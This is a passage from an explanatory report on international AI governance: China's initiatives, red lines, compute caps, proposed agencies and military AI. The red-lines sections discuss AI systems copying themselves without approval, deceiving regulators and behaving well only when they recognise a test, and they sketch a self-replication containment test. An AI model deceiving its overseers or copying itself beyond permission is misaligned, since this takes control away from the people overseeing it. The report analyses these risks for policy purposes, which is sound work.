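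The emphasis shifted when Brazil chaired BRICS the next year. The BRICS leaders' statement of July 2025 on AI governance put the needs of the Global South first and required global governance to respect sovereignty and operate under national rules and the UN Charter. Brazil's interest in development and inequality was consistent across the two compromises it hosted, but how much sovereignty language it accepted depended on its partners.

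India also wanted a larger role for developing countries, but it aimed to supply technology as well as receive it. GIGA describes Indian training and technical assistance for South and Southeast Asia, much of it in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, that other services can build on. India set up regional centres for sharing knowledge of AI, for example in healthcare, and sought investment in making chips at home. It had also joined the Seoul ministers in naming severe risks from frontier models. It is therefore misleading to call India a follower of China on AI, and its neighbours may benefit if the two countries compete to train their officials.

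### Does sovereignty protect surveillance?

Critics of China's position argue that its language about sovereignty gives governments an excuse to spy on their own people. Suppose a company sells facial recognition cameras to a foreign government, which uses them to track opposition politicians. Under the Initiative, the company should respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey local law. If local law allows the tracking, the company has complied, and any foreign government that objects risks being accused of interference.

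The concern has some basis in practice. GIGA reports that China has built AI into its own sophisticated surveillance infrastructure, exported technology to the Middle East and North Africa, and taken part in Zimbabwe's surveillance systems. These examples show that the principle of non-interference suits an exporter of such systems, but they don't prove that the Initiative caused any sale, since a government intent on surveillance has little need for a diplomatic text to justify it.

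Defenders can reply that Western governments protect their security services too. The Council of Europe's treaty lets states exempt national security activities, and GIGA notes that even the Paris summit statement affirmed states' control over their own AI strategies. The comparison is only partly fair, because activities exempt from the treaty must still comply with human rights law, which citizens and courts can invoke. China's texts include privacy and non-discrimination as principles but leave each government to decide whether it has respected them.

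Governments also invoke sovereignty for reasons unrelated to surveillance. A country may want to keep its health records within its borders or require a foreign chatbot to work in local languages. The African Union's strategy combines such aims with human rights duties, so the objection applies to sovereignty claimed without such duties, not to every government that uses the word.

### Does Chinese assistance create dependence?

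Another objection is that China's help will make poorer countries dependent on China. If a government trains its officials in Shanghai, runs its hospitals on Chinese models and stores its data in centres built by Chinese companies, changing supplier later will be expensive. The government may also become reluctant to oppose China in negotiations on AI or anything else.

China's best answer is that many of its models are open. Anyone with suitable computers can download such a model, change it and keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. GIGA cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that people in Africa have used in education and agriculture. It says that such adaptable models support work in indigenous languages and reduce reliance on tools built around English. Open models reduce dependence on the developer, but users still need chips, electricity and engineers, and those may come from a single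 foreign supplier.

China and others add that Western controls create dependence. GIGA argues that the United States, the EU and several partners have in effect tried to monopolise AI chip production by restricting exports to China, and that such barriers leave low-income countries highly dependent on the leading AI states. Chatham House also observes that developing countries mostly rely on the United States or China for frontier technology.

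This is persuasive as a charge of inconsistency, since Western governments can hardly warn Africa about relying on one supplier while trying to weaken the main alternative. But it does not refute the objection, because a country can depend on both powers at once. The practical remedy is several suppliers and some capacity at home, which is roughly what the African Union asks for and what GIGA sees in African governments' attempts to stay neutral.

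Dependence on foreign technology may also weaken guardrails. Chatham House argues that middle powers have become less willing to accept strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. A government that hopes an American or Chinese company will build a data centre has a reason not to regulate that company. This supports the view that access and safety should be negotiated together, since a country with other options can be more demanding.

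### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and, on the same day, published its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which calls AI an international public good. Beijing presented the organization as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Beijing needed to describe it this way because a new body headquartered in Shanghai is hard to reconcile with the claim that the UN should be the main channel.

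For almost a year no other country announced it would join. Then, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres present. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and reports that ten of the signatories are African and twelve are Asian.

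Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) calls the approval a ratification. The organization was still preparing to become fully operational.

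The new body's membership is substantial but much smaller than the support China received at the UN. More than 140 states co-sponsored the capacity-building resolution, while at least 13 of the 54 African states have joined the organization. Co-sponsoring a resolution involves almost no commitment, but joining an organization brings obligations and a visible association with its host. Some governments may be waiting to see what it does. Until more of them join, the UN figures are poor evidence that the Global South wants China to lead.

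The signatories don't form a single bloc either. Brazil had agreed to the G20's language on human rights, and Indonesia had joined the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "who are being left behind in the AI race". Governments can accept China's help on those terms without adopting the rest of its programme.

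RCC, a regional communications organisation based in Russia, lists the new body's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. It also lists safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among the objectives. The standards may matter most. If members adopt common specifications that Chinese products already meet, Chinese companies will have an advantage in 38 markets, though buyers may find it easier to combine equipment from different makers.

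The agreement and the Council of Europe's convention are both treaties, but the agreement gained more signatures in four months than the convention did in two years. The convention requires its parties to give people a way to challenge certain decisions made by AI. The functions that RCC lists for China's organization would help members build and share AI but include no comparable duty to restrict it.

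### Shared computing power at Bridgetown

In November 2026 Barbados, a small developing country, hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to Xinhua, she also reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

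The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly guarantee countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs.

In such a pool, several countries could share one cluster of chips that none could afford or keep busy alone. A hospital might use it for a week to adapt an open model to a local language, and a university might use it the week after. A regulator could use it to check how a foreign product behaves before a ministry buys it, so the same machines would serve both development and safety. The pool would not train a frontier model, but none of these uses requires that.

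Members of a regional computing pool would have to agree on where to put the cluster, who pays for the electricity and whose work runs first. Frequent power cuts at the site would waste expensive chips, and putting the cluster in the region's richest country might reproduce the old inequality within the region. The pools would still need GPUs from abroad. Nvidia, the leading maker, is American, so even a pool that reduced its members' reliance on foreign cloud companies could still depend on the US government's permission to buy the chips.

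## Red lines and an international AI agency

The UN's new institutions cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model, and under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own danger thresholds. Some scientists and campaigners thought these measures were too weak for the worst risks. They wanted governments to agree in advance on red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that states would prohibit outright.

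Safety rules usually follow accidents, but supporters of red lines argued that some AI capabilities would not leave time to respond after one. When a plane crashes, investigators have time to find the fault, and airlines have time to repair the rest of the fleet. If a developer published a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, however, nobody could recall the copies, and borders would not contain the outbreak. A system that spread from server to server faster than people could shut it down would pose the same problem.

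### The statements from Beijing and Venice

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, began in Britain in October 2023. Twenty-four experts signed a joint statement at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, also signed.

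The signatories compared the task to the cooperation that helped to prevent nuclear war. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* contains five lines, which they called a non-exhaustive list. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- seek undue power or influence
- help people to develop weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
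- deceive its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The ban on deception protects the other four, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on a system that hides what it can do.

The third meeting, in Venice that September, turned to enforcement. Bengio and Yao returned, and Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) also names Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The participants thought that highly capable systems were likely within decades but could arrive at any time. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, explains that they therefore wanted emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would meet, register models and make developers disclose information about them.

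IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also called for independent research on safety and verification, and for a "safety assurance framework". Under the framework, developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. An international body would bring the authorities together and could later set standards for checking that each country enforced the framework. Countries could refuse market access to products that did not comply. The signatories regarded this body as a first step and expected that states would eventually have to go further.

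The two statements show that prominent scientists in both countries could agree on a list of dangers and an outline of enforcement. They are weaker evidence that governments could agree, since a former vice-minister can't commit China to anything. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says expert dialogues like these informed later official negotiations. States have not put the five red lines into a treaty.

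### The demands in *Science*

Several of the same people helped write a more detailed proposal for what governments should do, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. The 25 authors included Yao, Russell, Xue and Zhang, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

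They wanted governments to have insight into AI development much earlier. Regulators would protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, register frontier systems and monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors would have access to a model from the start of its development, and could examine its internal workings and train it further to see what other people might make it do.

Developers would also carry the burden of proof. Before taking a risky step, they would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep the danger within limits set by the government. Airlines and makers of medical devices already work this way. Bengio and colleagues argued for the change on the grounds that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a computer in one test might succeed with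 different instructions or better tools. An advanced system might also behave well only because it recognises the test.

Bengio and colleagues argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems, limit their autonomy in important roles, and halt work on them until adequate protections exist. Security would have to withstand hackers working for foreign states. They also asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

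Nobody knew when, or whether, such systems would appear, so strict rules might sacrifice real benefits to prevent a danger that never arose. Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A sceptic who expects slow progress can support such rules because, if progress is slow, they would restrict little. But governments would have to agree in advance on the milestones and how to measure them, and they had not done so by the Paris summit.

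### A panel, an inspectorate or a joint laboratory

The plan in *Science* relied mainly on strong national regulators. Others looked for an international institution and usually started from one that already existed.

A scientific panel like the IPCC would establish what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The IPCC could build a shared account of climate change because scientists everywhere could measure the atmosphere for themselves and governments took part in its work. With frontier AI, companies hold much of the evidence, and a panel's reports go out of date quickly. States were able to agree in 2024 to create a panel partly because it would have no power over anyone who ignored it.

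The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has far more power. States approved its statute in 1956, and its role grew under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United Nations advisory body described the arrangement as an exchange in which states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and accept safeguards against making weapons. By 2024, 182 states had signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA relies on inspections and monitoring, backed by the threat of action in the UN Security Council.

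The advisory body saw clear limits to the comparison. Nuclear weapons require particular materials, such as enriched uranium, and governments control much of the supply. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas turning AI into a weapon "promises to be neither". "AI" is a much vaguer term than "enriched uranium", and companies as well as states hold the most powerful systems.

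Supporters of an inspectorate answer that inspectors could track advanced chips much as they track uranium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites earlier research that called compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A handful of companies make the chips, and a large data centre uses a great deal of electricity.

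Each side is right about a different stage of AI development. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in a few places, which inspectors could plausibly watch. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and a thief can copy a model's weights but not uranium. An AI inspectorate might therefore know who was training the largest models but have little control over a model that had leaked or that its developer had published.

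CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a joint AI laboratory. It pools money, talent and equipment for research that few countries could afford alone. Governments can cooperate on particle physics more easily because it is fundamental research with little immediate commercial or military value. Frontier AI has a great deal of both, so participants would want to keep their best ideas to themselves. The advisory body noted a precedent in nuclear power, where an early plan to pool fuel for peaceful use failed.

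Some proposals went well beyond the CERN model by giving the joint laboratory a monopoly. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued that frontier work should take place in one secure international facility. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, drafted by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would allow very high-risk AI only in a joint laboratory and prohibit extreme-risk AI until adequate safeguards exist. CERN does not prevent physicists from building accelerators elsewhere, but under a monopoly AI companies would have to hand over their most valuable work or abandon it. This would reduce the pressure to race, but it would also put the most dangerous technology in one place, where a theft or a struggle for control could do enormous damage.

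### "A Narrow Path" and the cap on training

In October 2024 Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent human extinction from AI. Countries would first pass laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. The last step would be to develop powerful AI that people could control.

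The plan relies heavily on limits to computing power. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, explained how they would work in the interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. An agency like the IAEA would monitor countries' stocks of chips and check that they licensed developers. Governments would also cap the total computing power of each data centre. Inspectors could then calculate the "breakout time", or how long a rule-breaker would need to train a forbidden model with permitted equipment.

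ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposed licences for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second and for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A data centre at the first threshold, running at full speed, would need about 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to complete a training run at the second, which would give the authorities time to notice it.

Ten such data centres working together could in theory finish in under four months. Miotti replied that splitting a run between distant sites is inefficient because information travels much more slowly between them than between neighbouring chips. Miotti also said that sanctions could deter anyone from trying.

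Better training methods are a more lasting problem. Bengio and colleagues estimated that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, after five years a fixed cap would permit a model that had once needed nearly a hundred times the capped amount of computing power. Treaty drafters therefore plan to lower the limit regularly. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a yearly review in Geneva.

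Developers can also get better results by letting a trained model run longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not prevent. Miotti admitted that this "challenges" the approach. He suggested that regulators also compare AI systems with remote workers and treat any system that outperforms them as having crossed the compute threshold.

Drafters have never agreed on where to set the limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, describes the agreement's terms in its *Summary*. The essay *Keep the Future Human* gives an example with a far higher limit than the agreement's.

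| Proposal or law | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues | 10²¹ FLOP | International controls begin |
| Agreement described by MIRI | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring |
| Bilge's draft treaty, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP | Development only in a joint laboratory |
| Agreement described by MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
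| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training licence |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Rules for models with systemic risk |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban |

The compute caps in the two outright bans differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because compute is only a proxy for danger. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as a first filter to identify models that need closer attention, and researchers have not identified the exact amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. A lower cap leaves a wider safety margin but also prohibits more work that would be useful.

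A cap also needs regulators who can resist pressure. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an analysis of how the plan might fail in China, doubts that any Chinese regulator could be as independent as the plan assumes. Local officials might protect a successful AI laboratory, as officials in Hebei and Shandong once under-reported air pollution to protect their industries. But the paper considers China's civil nuclear sector a success. There, IAEA inspectors work alongside competent Chinese agencies that are under Communist Party control. Technical competence and outside inspection may therefore matter more than formal independence.

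### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

Guterres had asked his advisory body to consider the possible functions, form and timing of a new international AI agency. The body put off the idea because nobody had yet made the case for enforcement powers and member states were reluctant to create an expensive new organisation. It also wanted to propose measures that states could achieve within a year.

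The United Nations advisory body did say what might change its mind. It gave three possible thresholds:

- the prospect that someone would develop AI systems that people could not control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
- signs of superintelligence, which it did not see in the systems of 2024

An international AI agency could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states meet their obligations. It could also coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses of AI.

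The advisory body recognised that AI systems are fast and hard to understand, so a response that begins only after a threat emerges may come too late. It proposed that experts monitor the risks and that the scientific panel commission research on them. That would give states a warning but not an institution ready to act on it. The IAEA's statute came twelve years before the treaty that expanded the agency's role, and an AI agency would also need time to recruit staff and win access to companies.

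A quicker option is for states to restrict market access. In civil aviation, countries accept each other's aircraft because they follow common safety standards, and a country that falls short can lose access to foreign airports. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Robert Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify countries' AI regulation and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The Venice signatories had the same kind of penalty in mind. Such a penalty could put pressure on a country that wants to export AI, but it would do little to stop a government from building a dangerous system for its own use.

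### Can a ban on self-replication be precise enough?

Any institution that enforces a red line must be able to tell when a system has crossed it. The first Beijing red line is a good test of that ability. The IDAIS signatories wrote that no system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people had explicitly approved and helped. They meant the rule to cover both exact copies and new systems the AI creates.

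Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to keep a company's website running. Traffic rises overnight, and the agent starts a second copy of itself to handle it. If the engineer's instruction counts as explicit approval, almost any broad instruction could authorise copying. If it doesn't, ordinary use of AI agents would break the rule.

The words "able to" are also hard to apply. A model can copy itself only if it has access to its own weights and a computer that can run them, so the same model might be unable to do this in a sealed laboratory but able to on a customer's server. The rule therefore has to cover a model's equipment and permissions as well as the model itself.

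A regulator could write a narrower rule requiring developers to keep a model's weights out of its reach until it had passed a test in a simulated network. Testers would give the model a week and a fixed budget. It would fail if it rented a server, moved its weights there and started a working copy without permission. Inspectors could check that the model had no access to its weights, and another laboratory could repeat the test. The advisory body mentioned a useful precedent from 1975, when limits on gene-splicing tied the level of containment to the estimated risk. In practice, those limits prohibited some high-risk experiments that nobody could be sure of containing.

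Passing the test would not prove that a model was safe, for the reasons Bengio and colleagues gave in *Science*, so the regulator would need a margin for error. It could require extra safeguards once a model completed most of the steps. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model can do well on a test of dangerous knowledge without being able to help anyone cause harm, so failing would not prove that a model was dangerous. A test in which the model must carry out the whole replication is less prone to this problem than one in which it only describes the steps.

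The ban on self-improvement is much harder to define. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues observed that programmers were already using AI to write code, collect data and design chips, all of which can help build the next AI system. *A Narrow Path* contains a similar ban on AIs improving other AIs, but tries to narrow it by covering only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not software that people write by hand. One reader replied that this definition would still include nearly every useful modern system, such as ChatGPT. Another suspected that the ban would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to matter.

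A regulator could therefore enforce a ban on unauthorised copying if lawmakers turned it into rules about access and containment. To limit self-improvement, it would first need a way to measure how much of the work the AI was doing and how much this had sped up progress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a June 2026 plan in which a frontier developer proposed that the American government's testing centre do this measurement.

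### The demand for red lines by 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, who later became a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly in New York. The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They gave examples of possible prohibitions but left the final choice to governments.

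States have reached no such agreement, with less than a month to go. Burnham's insistence that humans must keep control of AI is close to the Call's purpose, but none of the four guardrails in the proposed Manchester Compact prohibits a particular capability. Guterres wants states to develop his proposed framework by late 2027, almost a year after the Call's deadline.

Some campaigners have gone further and called for a ban on superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The agreement that MIRI supports would prohibit its members from developing superintelligence and allow sanctions against others who tried. If sanctions failed, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against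 the facilities involved. Such an attack on a country with nuclear weapons could cause the kind of catastrophe that the agreement is meant to prevent. Miotti had warned in 2024 that the alternative to cooperation was war, and that forcing a nuclear power to stop would be very difficult.

Progress in AI since 2024 has strengthened the case for limits. The advisory body's first threshold required only the prospect of uncontrollable systems, and by July 2026 the UN's scientific panel had found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous ones. The risk now seems serious enough for states to consider the agency that the advisory body set aside in 2024.

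The same progress has made limits more disruptive. In early 2024, a ban on AI that improves AI would have restricted a practice that was just beginning. The developers it would bind now depend on AI for much of their programming. A low cap on training would prevent companies from replacing models that their customers already use. Rules on containment and dangerous tests would disrupt less of this work than a ban on large training runs, so governments could adopt those rules sooner, but they would also do less to slow progress toward superintelligence.

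## Limits on military AI

Most of the agreements described so far leave out armed forces. The UN's scientific panel is limited to studying civilian AI, and the Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence. States discuss military AI mainly at arms talks in Geneva and at conferences hosted by individual governments. The World Economic Forum's leading example of a guardrail is an agreement on AI in conflict decisions. Such an agreement therefore depends on separate negotiations, which have their own rules and opponents.

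### How AI could escalate a conflict

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with unmanned boats. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel. The other navy's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack and fires. The first navy's software fires back. A human captain might have waited or radioed headquarters, but this exchange is over in seconds, and the two governments must then decide how to respond to an attack neither ordered.

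The World Economic Forum saw a high potential for miscalculation if states let weapons choose their own targets or even their own goals. It also worried about autonomous cyber weapons, whose effects could spread unpredictably through connected networks. Competition makes the problem worse. If a navy learns that its rival's boats react within seconds, it has a strong reason to remove its own human checks, because a crew that stops to confirm an attack may lose the fight.

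The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarises the views that states sent to the UN that year. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) puts the number of states at 73. Several feared that unpredictable weapons, faster warfare and interactions between machines would escalate conflicts. They also pointed out that autonomous weapons reduce the risk of casualties for the side that uses them. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be more willing to start a conflict deliberately.

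### Weapons that attack and software that advises

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Weapons that fit this definition have existed for decades. Phalanx, a gun on American warships, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because a human gunner would be too slow. Several states wanted to exempt such defensive systems from any new rules. They argued that the systems run on deterministic algorithms, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and that armies had used them for decades without legal controversy.

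Targeting software searches drone footage, intercepted calls and other data, and recommends people or buildings to attack. An officer then approves or rejects each recommendation, and a pilot or artillery crew may carry out the strike. Because a person makes the decision, such software is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition.

That distinction depends on how carefully the officer reviews each recommendation. An officer who receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. The United States accepted in its 2024 submission to the UN that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any. Several other states told the UN Secretary-General that nominal human input, which does not really affect how a system selects or attacks targets, was not enough.

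The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, while the Forum's example covers any use of AI in conflict decisions. Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would therefore address only part of the Forum's request. An early-warning program that controls no weapons, for instance, could help start a war by mistaking a military exercise for an invasion.

### The case for a treaty

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Austria, one of the governments leading the campaign for a treaty, set out its own version of the proposal in a 2024 submission to the UN.

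Austria wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and those that target people in ways that violate human dignity. All other autonomous weapons would have to remain under "meaningful human control", which means an operator must understand how the weapon works and assess the place where it will operate. If necessary, the operator must also limit how long it runs, how far it travels, how many attacks it makes and what it may attack.

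An army might, for example, send a drone to find and destroy tanks across 100 square kilometres for six hours. Before launch, the operator would need to know how the drone recognises a tank and whether the area contains tractors or buses that the drone could mistake for tanks. If refugees entered the area in the third hour, the operator's original assessment would no longer hold. Austria's approach could require a shorter mission or a smaller area.

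International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Austria agreed that these rules apply to autonomous weapons but did not think they were developed enough to deal with such weapons. The rules do not specify how long a drone may search unsupervised, or how well its operator must be able to predict its behavior.

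Supporters of a treaty also object that states largely police themselves. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. But the UN Secretary-General recorded that no rules govern how they conduct these reviews and that they don't have to publish the results. This means that an army's rivals and its own country's citizens can't check its decision that a drone is lawful.

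Austria also warned of an arms race and of armed groups acquiring the weapons. It expected governments to use them outside war, such as in policing, where human rights law limits force more strictly than humanitarian law. These risks are reasons to act before the weapons become common, since a state is less likely to give up a weapon its army already relies on.

The objection about secret reviews is especially strong because states cannot answer it by restating existing law. Even with a treaty, they could answer it only by also agreeing to share some information with each other. Austria proposed regular international reviews of how parties implement the rules, but its submission did not specify who would examine the weapons' software.

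### The case for existing law and voluntary norms

The United States replied that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons because it binds the people who use them. A commander who launches a drone remains responsible for the attack, whatever software the drone runs. The law requires the commander not to use a weapon that will attack farmers, but it does not require the weapon itself to distinguish a farmer from a soldier.

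The American government also rejected "meaningful human control" as a standard, arguing that control and judgment are different. A pilot who loses consciousness in a dive, for example, is nominally in control of the aircraft. The US Air Force has a system that takes over when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. The system does what the pilot would want by briefly removing human control. American policy therefore requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the weapon and the situation.

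The United States argues, partly on humanitarian grounds, that autonomous weapons could save civilians. A guided weapon that recognises a tank and ignores the bus beside it does less harm than an unguided shell. New bans might slow the development of precise weapons and leave armies with cruder ones. Engineers can also consider the law while designing an autonomous weapon, months before it is used in combat, for example by programming it to abort an attack in certain circumstances.

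One proposal is to spread good practice among armies through voluntary norms. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Its ten measures include legal reviews, training for operators, rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Because the declaration applies to all military AI, it covers targeting software as well as autonomous weapons.

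The argument about precision depends on how well the weapons perform in real wars, and outsiders rarely see the test results. It is also an argument against a total ban on autonomous weapons, which Austria did not propose. A treaty that allowed precise anti-tank weapons within certain limits would keep most of the benefit of precision. The American case is more persuasive against rigid technical definitions, which could soon become outdated.

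The two positions on a treaty overlap. In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles to the Geneva talks that also divide autonomous weapons into those to prohibit and those to regulate.

| | Austria's proposed treaty | American-led draft articles |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control; weapons that target people in ways that violate human dignity | Weapons designed to target civilians, to cause excessive civilian harm every time, or to attack without commanders and operators being responsible |
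| Rules for other autonomous weapons | Meaningful human control, with limits on time, area, targets and number of attacks as needed | Good faith and due diligence, considering the weapon's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency |
| Source of the rules | New binding law | Existing humanitarian law |

Austria's second ban could prohibit a drone that hunts individual soldiers, depending on how negotiators defined a violation of dignity. But the draft articles would allow an army to use the drone if the operator reasonably expected it to attack only lawful targets. Most of what the draft articles prohibit is already illegal, so they would clarify the law for armies without requiring them to give up much.

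### The conferences and votes of 2024

Supporters of a treaty wanted to show how many states were on their side. Austria hosted a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April with more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called it "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

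Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, reports that most of the states represented at the conference favoured negotiating a treaty. They included Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred to continue the talks in Geneva. Their preference concerned where to negotiate and did not in itself rule out a binding agreement.

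The Vienna conference produced only a chair's summary, which committed only Austria. RUSI's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* adds that Austria was prepared to begin negotiations without the reluctant states. Support for a treaty may have been stronger at the conference than among governments generally, because the host was campaigning for one.

South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain in Seoul on 9 and 10 September. About 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed its Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint calls for human responsibility for military AI, compliance with international law, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese leaders affirmed the last of these principles separately in November. China sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse the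 Blueprint, although it had backed a shorter call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. A year earlier, the World Economic Forum had listed China, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the states that opposed a similar draft or abstained.

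The UN General Assembly resolution noted Guterres's calls for a treaty but did not open negotiations. It arranged two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 and asked the experts in Geneva to finish their work, preferably by the end of that year. Governments that opposed binding rules could consistently support this text, and not all of the 166 votes in favor were votes for a treaty.

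| Text | Support | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, led by the United States | More than 50 states by the end of 2024 | Voluntary |
| Vienna chair's summary, April 2024 | 144 states attended; none signed | None |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 states, without China | Voluntary |
| General Assembly resolution 79/62, December 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions | Recommendation |

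The widest support went to a resolution that asked states only to continue discussions. Fewer states accepted the American and South Korean texts, which contain voluntary standards for armies.

### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

While diplomats discussed autonomous weapons, armies were already using software to recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often approved strikes on them after only a brief check. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts, who had to verify each target. AI reportedly contributed to targeting again in the 2026 war on Iran, where responsibility is also disputed.

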